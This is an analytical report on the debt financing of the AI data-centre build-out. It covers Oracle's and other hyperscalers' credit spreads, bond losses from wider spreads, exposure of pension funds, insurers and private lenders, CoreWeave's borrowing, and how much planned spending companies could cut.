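The rise in Oracle's CDS price is harder to explain by bond supply. The hyperscalers sold no highly rated dollar bonds in September 2026, but the price rose by about 40 basis points between the start of that month and 7 October. Its record in July followed the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model that made investors doubt the profits of companies spending heavily on AI. BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide* reports that the price rose by 21 basis points on 4 December, after reports that OpenAI, Oracle's largest customer, had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20 percent. Both events bore directly on whether Oracle can pay its landlords and lenders, and neither added bonds to the market.

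SpaceX fits both explanations. Its price reached a record in October on news of the $40 billion plan, which meant more bonds for investors to absorb and a more indebted company.

### Was the risk underpriced?

S&P Global (2026) had taken a similar view to Allianz in March, when it reported that CDS prices for technology companies rated BBB and BB were near their lowest in a decade despite record AI borrowing, which left them vulnerable to bad news. Weinberg, however, thought selling protection on large companies with strong balance sheets was attractive because they would hold up better than most borrowers in many crises.

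Prices have since moved in the direction Allianz predicted. Oracle's CDS price rose from about 204 at the start of September to 385 three months later, so anyone who sold protection before the study came out has a large loss on paper. But the September price could still have been reasonable at the time, because investors learned only later that OpenAI had missed its revenue goal. The rise is therefore stronger evidence for Allianz's forecast of spread risk than for its claim that investors had overlooked the leases.

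MSCI found that by late July, spreads at every hyperscaler except Apple had begun to follow share prices. This helps to separate these explanations. Bond supply alone would be less likely to produce that pattern, because a company can sell new bonds without its shares falling. MSCI suggests that investors are watching AI more closely across all their holdings. But the bonds moved much less than the shares, so the correlation is evidence of a shared worry rather than a large expected loss.

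Bond supply and hedging probably explain most of the widening in Microsoft's, Alphabet's and Amazon's spreads up to July. Meta's spread reflects bond supply and some real weakening in its credit, and Oracle's mostly reflects doubts about whether its customers will pay. Allianz's sixfold multiple is poor evidence that markets are underpricing credit risk at any of these five companies.

### What a wider spread costs a bondholder

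Duration measures how sensitive a bond's price is to its yield. It is close to the average number of years an investor waits for the bond's payments, with larger payments counting for more. A bond with a duration of seven loses about 7 percent of its value if its yield rises by one percentage point. For small changes,

percentage loss ≈ duration × increase in yield

If government yields stay the same, a spread widening of 20 basis points, or 0.2 percentage points, therefore causes a loss of 7 × 0.2 = 1.4 percent, or $140,000 on $10 million of bonds. At the 83-basis-point spread that MUFG gives for dollar technology bonds in July, an investor would need about twenty months of spread income to recover the loss.

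The table applies this to bonds that pay 5 percent interest and start at par. Each loss is calculated by repricing the bond in full, because the duration formula slightly overstates large price falls.

| Bond | Duration | Loss if spread widens 20 basis points | Loss if spread widens 50 basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.3 | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| 9 years | 7.1 | 1.4% | 3.5% |
| 30 years | 15.4 | 3.0% | 7.3% |
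| 100 years | 19.8 | 3.8% | 9.0% |

A 50-basis-point widening in the spread lowers the price of the thirty-year bond by 7.3 percent. For an investor who bought at a spread of 98 basis points, as buyers of Meta's thirty-year bond did, that loss equals more than seven years of compensation for credit risk.

Larger moves than this have already happened. SpaceX's thirty-year spread rose by 63 basis points in its first 24 days, which would have cost a buyer at issue roughly 8 percent. Oracle's 2031 bonds yielded 8.47 percent on 4 December, according to BriefTea. If that is the bond that yielded 6.23 percent in August, its price fell by nearly 8 percent in four months, even though it had less than five years left until maturity. Oracle's CDS price rose by about 185 basis points over the same period, so credit risk, rather than government yields, explains most of the fall.

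### Pension funds, insurers and index funds

For a broad bond portfolio, the direct loss is small. Suppose a pension fund has $10 billion of corporate bonds with an average duration of seven years, and 10.5 percent of the money is in technology. If technology spreads widen by 50 basis points and nothing else moves, the fund loses about $37 million, or 0.4 percent. If spreads on all its bonds widen by that much, it loses about $350 million.

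The second case has become more likely as AI borrowing spreads to other industries. City AM's *Big Tech's AI borrowing boom tests US bond market* reports that utilities, industrial companies and energy firms have also borrowed to supply data centres. It quotes the investment firm Apollo's warning that holdings which look diversified increasingly amount to "a single macro trade on AI". A fund that owns Oracle's bonds, a power company's bonds and Nvidia's shares may see all three fall together. MSCI's correlations are consistent with this.

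How much wider credit spreads hurt a pension fund depends partly on how it values the pensions it owes. US companies discount their pension obligations at the yields of high-quality corporate bonds, so wider spreads on those bonds also reduce the reported value of the obligations. Dutch funds discount at close to risk-free rates, so wider spreads don't reduce their reported obligations, which gives them more reason to heed Allianz Trade's warning. A fund that can hold its bonds to maturity still gets its money back unless the company defaults.

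Life insurers can usually hold them that long. They are more exposed to downgrades, which can force them to set aside more capital, and to debt outside the public bond market. BIS officials warned in March that off-balance-sheet financing was increasing insurers' and private credit funds' exposure to the hyperscalers, according to Bloomberg's *AI Hyperscalers' Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026). An insurer that holds both Meta's bonds and the debt of a vehicle whose only tenant is Meta depends on Meta for both. Privately placed debt also trades rarely, so its reported value may stay the same for months after public bonds have fallen.

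Index funds have the least choice over how much of each company's debt they hold. Most bond indices weight companies by their outstanding debt, so a company that borrows more becomes a larger part of the fund, whether or not the new debt has made it riskier. Allianz Trade advises investors to consider commitments and share-price volatility when deciding how much of a company's debt to own. An active manager can follow that advice by buying fewer of Oracle's bonds or choosing shorter-dated ones, but an index fund has to hold them in proportion to their weight until Oracle leaves the index. It would then have to sell at the same time as every other fund that tracks the index.

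## What it means for financing the AI build-out

The companies building most of the AI infrastructure no longer earn enough to pay for it. On 30 November 2026, Moody's forecast that the five hyperscalers and the cloud company CoreWeave would spend about $800 billion on capital projects in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Their operations brought in $644 billion after dividends in the year to June, according to 金融界's *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026). Investors have to supply the difference, so the companies' creditworthiness now affects how much they can build and what it costs them.

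### The size of the gap

If cash flow stayed at $644 billion, the six companies would need $156 billion in outside financing in 2026 and at least $356 billion in 2027. Cash flow will probably grow, which would reduce both amounts.

| Yearly growth in cash flow | Gap in 2026 | Gap in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $156bn | $356bn |
| 10% | $125bn | $257bn |
| 20% | $95bn | $153bn |
| 34% | $55bn | About zero |

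(The table assumes capital spending of exactly $1 trillion in 2027.)

The financing need is larger than these totals suggest. One company's surplus doesn't cover another's deficit, and S&P expects deficits of $71 billion at Meta in 2027 and nearly $42 billion at Oracle in its current fiscal year. The companies also need cash to repay maturing bonds. Developers borrow too, to build the data centres that the hyperscalers rent, and much of that spending never appears in the hyperscalers' capital expenditure.

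The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates of more than $5 trillion in AI infrastructure spending over five years. About half of that, or roughly $500 billion a year, would come from external financing, mostly debt.

Moody's expects demand for AI computing to hold up in 2027, but it expects shortages of chips and power to make construction slower and more expensive. Delays would push some spending into 2028 and narrow the 2027 gap. They would also postpone the revenue the companies need to repay what they have already borrowed.

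### Where the money can come from

The table lists the main sources, roughly from the simplest to those that depend most on somebody else's credit.

| Source | Main limit | Effect of a weaker rating or wider spread |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash | Capital spending already exceeds it | None directly |
| Bonds | How much of one borrower's debt investors will hold | Each new bond costs more |
| New shares | Existing shareholders' tolerance for dilution | None directly, but share prices often fall at the same time |
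| Leases and special purpose vehicles | The tenant's credit and the landlord's own money | The vehicle's debt weakens with the tenant, and the landlord has to put in more |
| Private credit | The willingness of fund investors, insurers and banks | Higher rates, smaller loans or no loan |
| Supplier finance and guarantees | The supplier's own credit | The supplier's promise is worth less to a lender |

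The five hyperscalers could supplement their operating cash with about $350 billion of liquid cash and investments. That would cover the largest 2027 gap in the first table, but it would use up their reserves, so they could do it only once.

Each 10 basis points of spread on $100 billion of new bonds adds $100 million a year in interest. The table uses an assumed government bond yield of 4.4 percent, about the level implied by Oracle's bonds in August.

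| Terms on $100 billion of new debt | Interest rate | Yearly interest |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of 100 basis points | 5.4% | $5.4bn |
| Spread 20 basis points wider, as in Allianz's stress test | 5.6% | $5.6bn |
| Spread 50 basis points wider | 5.9% | $5.9bn |
| Yield on Oracle's 2031 bonds in August 2026 | 6.23% | $6.2bn |
| Yield on Oracle's 2031 bonds on 4 December 2026 | 8.47% | $8.5bn |

An extra 50 basis points would cost Microsoft $500 million a year, or 0.3 percent of its current operating income, which would hardly change its plans. The rise in Oracle's yield between August and December would cost Oracle $2.2 billion a year, about 7 percent of its EBITDA in fiscal 2026.

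These costs build up slowly because most existing bonds pay a fixed rate. When a company's spread widens, its existing bonds lose value immediately, but the company pays the wider spread only on new borrowing.

Companies' access to the bond market can change faster than their cost of borrowing. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports that the Bank expects the hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, about 8 percent of all investment-grade bonds sold worldwide. That is nearly twice the $156 billion gap, so the companies have apparently borrowed before they needed the money, as well as to refinance old debt.

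Debt raised by AI-related borrowers worldwide then fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September, according to Michael Parekh's (2026) newsletter article *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*. At September's pace, they would raise $276 billion in a year. Six companies alone would need more than that in 2027 if their cash flow did not grow. One slow month is a poor basis for a forecast, and SpaceX was planning a $40 billion financing by early October. But a data-centre executive whom Parekh quotes from the Financial Times said financing had become much harder.

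A company worried about its credit rating can sell shares instead of borrowing. Meta and Oracle plan to sell $95 billion and $20 billion of shares, which together would cover about a third of the largest 2027 gap. The company never has to repay this money, but its existing shareholders end up owning a smaller part of the company. If the share price falls by 20 percent, the company has to issue 25 percent more shares to raise the same amount. Companies supplying the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion of stock market value between June and mid-November, Schmedders writes, so raising money by selling shares became more expensive for many of them just as lenders were growing more cautious.

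### Special purpose vehicles and private lenders

Bankers told Insurance Journal (2026) that vehicles and joint ventures were becoming the usual way to finance AI data centres. Private credit funds, insurers and other institutions hold the debt.

These deals often leave little room for error. According to Schmedders, Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School estimates that Meta's Hyperion venture borrowed about 90 percent of the project's value and has $1.12 of cash for every $1 due on its debt. Hyperion's borrowing is already in place, but a similar new project would be sensitive to interest rates.

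Suppose a developer borrows $10 billion for a data centre worth $11.1 billion, at 6 percent over 20 years in equal yearly payments. The payments come to $872 million a year. With the same ratio of $1.12 in cash for every $1 due, the data centre has $976 million a year to cover them. If the interest rate rose to about 7.4 percent, the payments would take all of that cash. At that rate, lenders who still wanted the $1.12 ratio would lend only $8.9 billion, and the developer would have to put in $2.2 billion of its own money instead of $1.1 billion.

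A rise of 1.4 percentage points therefore doubles the developer's contribution. The hyperscaler could absorb the same increase on its own bonds, but fewer landlords might be able to build for it, or it might have to pay more rent.

Loans to AI companies still make up only 8 percent of all private credit, according to a BIS figure reported in Universal Asset Owners' *BIS paper says off-balance-sheet AI debt concentrates risk on a few hyperscalers*. If lenders lost a quarter of that money, private credit as a whole would lose 2 percent. Some funds would lose far more, because the loans are not spread evenly and many funds borrow to increase their returns.

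### CoreWeave and the value of a customer's credit

CoreWeave rents out computing power on Nvidia's chips, mostly to much larger companies. It can borrow at much lower interest rates against its customers' contracts than on its own credit.

*The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that about 96 percent of CoreWeave's debt costs roughly 7 percent a year, because most of its signed customers have top credit ratings. Buyers of its plain bonds, which are not backed by those customers' contracts, want 15 to 16 percent. Annual interest on $1 billion of debt would be about $70 million at the lower rate and about $155 million at the higher one.

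The difference comes partly from the customers' credit and partly from the order in which lenders are paid. Lenders with a contract as security have first claim on the customer's payments, while holders of unsecured bonds rely on whatever is left. The more contracts CoreWeave pledges, the less remains for the bondholders, so they have reason to ask for a higher return even if the business itself has not changed.

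A return of 15.5 percent, about 11 percentage points more than a government bond pays, also implies serious doubts about repayment. If lenders recover 40 percent in a default, that spread corresponds to a roughly 60 percent chance of default over five years. This is a little below the 68 percent that Duprey derived from CDS prices, and like that figure, it overstates the true chance.

Customer contracts do not remove the risk even for the better-protected lenders. Schmedders reports that one CoreWeave loan runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it. CoreWeave will need renewals or new customers to make the last two years of payments. Microsoft supplied about two thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, so one customer's decision could matter a great deal.

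Nvidia's promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold computing capacity is most valuable if CoreWeave loses a customer for reasons unrelated to the wider market, and less valuable in a general slump, when Nvidia would probably be selling fewer chips too.

Smaller cloud companies with no highly rated customers have to borrow on terms closer to those of CoreWeave's plain bonds. Moody's expects financing pressure to fall mainly on smaller cloud companies and AI developers if cash flow keeps lagging behind investment, according to 东方财富网's *穆迪：美国六大云服务商明年AI支出或超1万亿美元，融资风险向贷款机构转移* (2026). Allianz Trade put such cloud companies in its "danger zone" in February. It calculated that a $5 billion loss could put a small specialist out of business, while it thought a technology giant could absorb a loss ten times as large.

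### Different lenders, the same few customers

A lender that holds Meta bonds and stakes in data centres in Louisiana and Texas depends on Meta for all three, because Meta is behind both projects. The Texas venture, in El Paso, has the same ownership split as Hyperion, the Louisiana project, with funds run by the asset manager BlackRock in place of Blue Owl. The El Paso vehicle raised about $12.5 billion of bonds, which brings the two projects' debt to almost $40 billion.

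S&P treated the risks as connected. When it lowered its outlook on Meta to negative in October, it did the same for the debt of both vehicles. Meta was due to pay rent to both, although their buildings, owners and lenders were different.

CoreWeave's lenders are also varied. Schmedders lists the investment firms Blackstone, Magnetar and Carlyle and the Canadian pension manager CDPQ among the lenders in a $7.5 billion deal. A Fidelity mutual fund held CoreWeave bonds with a face value of about $40 million, a little over 1.6 percent of its portfolio. If those bonds lost half their value, the fund would lose only about 0.8 percent, but its other AI holdings would probably fall on the same day, adding to the loss.

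The tenants in turn depend on a small number of AI developers. OpenAI accounts for half of Oracle's $638 billion of contracted revenue, which would come to about $64 billion a year if paid evenly over five years. Actual payments will start lower and rise as data centres open.

If OpenAI could pay only 80 percent of that, Oracle would lose almost $13 billion of revenue a year, while most of its rent, power and interest bills would stay the same. The loss equals more than 40 percent of Oracle's EBITDA in fiscal 2026. EBITDA should be much higher by the time the contract is in full operation, but largely because of the contract itself.

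Even if Oracle's customers paid in full, its leases would still run longer than their contracts. If its $260 billion of future rent fell due evenly over 17 years, about $180 billion would be due after a five-year customer contract had ended. Revenue from any renewal would also have to cover new chips.

These customers are harder to assess because some of their investors are also their suppliers. *Circular relationships among AI firms*, a BIS study (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026), found that other AI companies provided 55.2 percent of the money invested in AI companies between 2021 and 2025. Of the money from other AI companies, 46.4 percent came from investors that were also suppliers or customers of the company they invested in. Multiplying the two shares suggests that about a quarter of all investment in AI companies came from their own suppliers or customers.

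Deals with such a supply link made up only 16.1 percent of the AI-to-AI deals by number but 46.4 percent by value, so they were on average about four and a half times as large as the others.

Such deals can make sense, because an AI developer needs a reliable supply of chips and a chipmaker may understand the developer's prospects better than a bank does. But if a supplier invests $10 billion in a developer that then spends $10 billion with the supplier, the resulting sales are weak evidence of what outside customers will pay. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that such financing makes underlying demand hard to gauge. Oracle's lenders depend on that demand, because Oracle's rent continues long after any supplier's investment has been spent.

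### How trouble could spread

In March the BIS identified three ways problems at the vehicles could spread to the wider financial system: difficulty refinancing their debt, a retreat by private lenders, and calls on guarantees. Banks are exposed to all three because they provide the vehicles with credit lines.

A typical data-centre business plan covers 25 to 30 years, but its financing lasts about 15, according to Allianz Trade. A developer that borrows in 2026 therefore has to refinance around 2041, when the building may need new chips and its first tenant may have left. If it can't, the original lenders could lose money even if the tenant had paid all its rent.

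A retreat by private lenders could do damage much sooner. They tend to lend freely when AI is doing well and pull back when it is not, which leaves half-planned projects without money. Guarantees like Meta's at Hyperion could come due at the same time.

Poor disclosure adds to the problem. The BIS warned in its annual report that lenders might find a borrower had pledged the same asset more than once, Fortune (2026) reported in June. If two lenders are both relying on the sale of the same $1 billion of chips, they cannot each recover $1 billion from it.

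Schmedders argues that all of this could happen if a large AI customer cut its spending plans, even without defaulting. If Meta stopped leasing new data centres, for example, it would keep paying rent on its existing ones, and its own bonds might even rise in price because it would need to borrow less. But developers who had bought land and ordered equipment in the hope of signing Meta would have no tenant. Their lenders would mark down the loans and might refuse to finance the next project, even one for Microsoft.

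A hyperscaler that cuts spending to protect its own credit can weaken the credit of other borrowers. The BIS expects a spending cut to reduce income at contractors, chipmakers, AI developers and private lenders at the same time. It is most concerned about construction and engineering firms because their balance sheets are comparatively weak.

According to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*, the ECB simulated a severe shock to private credit and found limited direct losses at euro-area financial institutions, but expected larger indirect effects, especially on insurers and pension funds. The limited direct losses are consistent with the small share of private credit that goes to AI companies. Most institutions would lose more from a fall in the shares and bonds they own than from loans to data centres.

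In February, Allianz Trade estimated that stock market values could fall by up to 30 percent if an AI bubble burst, three times the drop in the Allianz study's stress test.

### Can AI revenue repay the debt?

The best reason to expect repayment is that AI revenue has grown faster than most forecasters predicted. Benjamin Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

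This weakens the argument that the data centres will stand empty. But annualised revenue is a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year, before any costs. The contracts are also very large. OpenAI's payments to Oracle alone, which average about $64 billion a year, would take nearly two thirds of both developers' combined annualised revenue in July.

Todd's finding is consistent with reports that OpenAI missed its own fourth-quarter revenue goal, because a company can beat outside forecasts and still fall short of its own plans. Those plans determine how much computing it orders. Lenders need revenue to keep up with the contracts for that computing, which is harder than beating the superforecasters' predictions.

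Schmedders reports that the research firm Gartner projects AI revenue through 2030 will fall $4.9 trillion short of what data-centre owners need to cover their costs and earn a decent return. Lenders would not necessarily lose money, because shareholders take the first loss and owners can repay their debts even if they earn a poor return. Gartner's revenue projection could also be too low, as many earlier forecasts were.

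Income from advertising, software and ordinary cloud services also protects lenders to the strongest hyperscalers. In January's BIS study *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) judged the risks to financial stability to be moderate, but thought the boom could last only if AI companies met high earnings expectations. Moody's thinks most of the large companies can take on more debt, and expects more of the risk to move to those who finance the data centres.

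### What the companies could stop spending

The six companies would have to cut their planned 2027 capital spending by about 36 percent to keep it within that year's cash flow of $644 billion. Such a cut would barely reduce some of their obligations.

| Spending | Can the company cut it? | When would it save cash? |
|---|---|---|
| Rent on existing leases | Rarely | When the lease term ends |
| Uncommenced leases | Rarely, unless the landlord fails to deliver | Usually only after the first term |
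| Firm chip and server orders | Usually not | After the last ordered delivery |
| Take-or-pay cloud or power contracts | Only above the minimum | When the contract ends |
| Data centres the company is building itself | Partly, by delaying later phases | Within months |
| Chips it has not yet ordered | Yes | From the delivery date it avoids |
| Leases it has not yet signed | Yes | Two or three years later, when rent would have begun |

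Leases that have been signed but have not yet started are the hardest to escape. Purchase commitments will end sooner, but the companies have been adding new ones faster than the old ones fall due. A company also cannot withdraw a guarantee just to save money.

Meta's accounts show roughly how much of its planned spending it could still cut. In October it had $121 billion of contractual payments due in 2027, while S&P expected capital spending of more than $225 billion that year. Even if all the contractual payments were for capital projects, Meta would have about $104 billion left to cut. S&P forecasts a $71 billion deficit, which Meta could eliminate by cutting about two thirds of that uncommitted spending. Some of the contracts are for cloud services, which are not capital spending, so Meta could probably cut more than $104 billion.

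Slowing construction is riskier for Oracle than for Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, which have large businesses that do not depend on the next data centre. Oracle needs to finish its data centres to earn the revenue its customers have promised, and if it cancelled them, it could still owe rent without earning anything from them.

The amount of 2027 spending that Meta could still cut is shrinking quickly. Its contractual payments for that year rose by about $40 billion between July and October. Another increase of that size by January would leave about $64 billion uncommitted by the same cautious count, which is less than the deficit. Meta would then need some of the money from its planned share sale even if it ordered nothing more for 2027.
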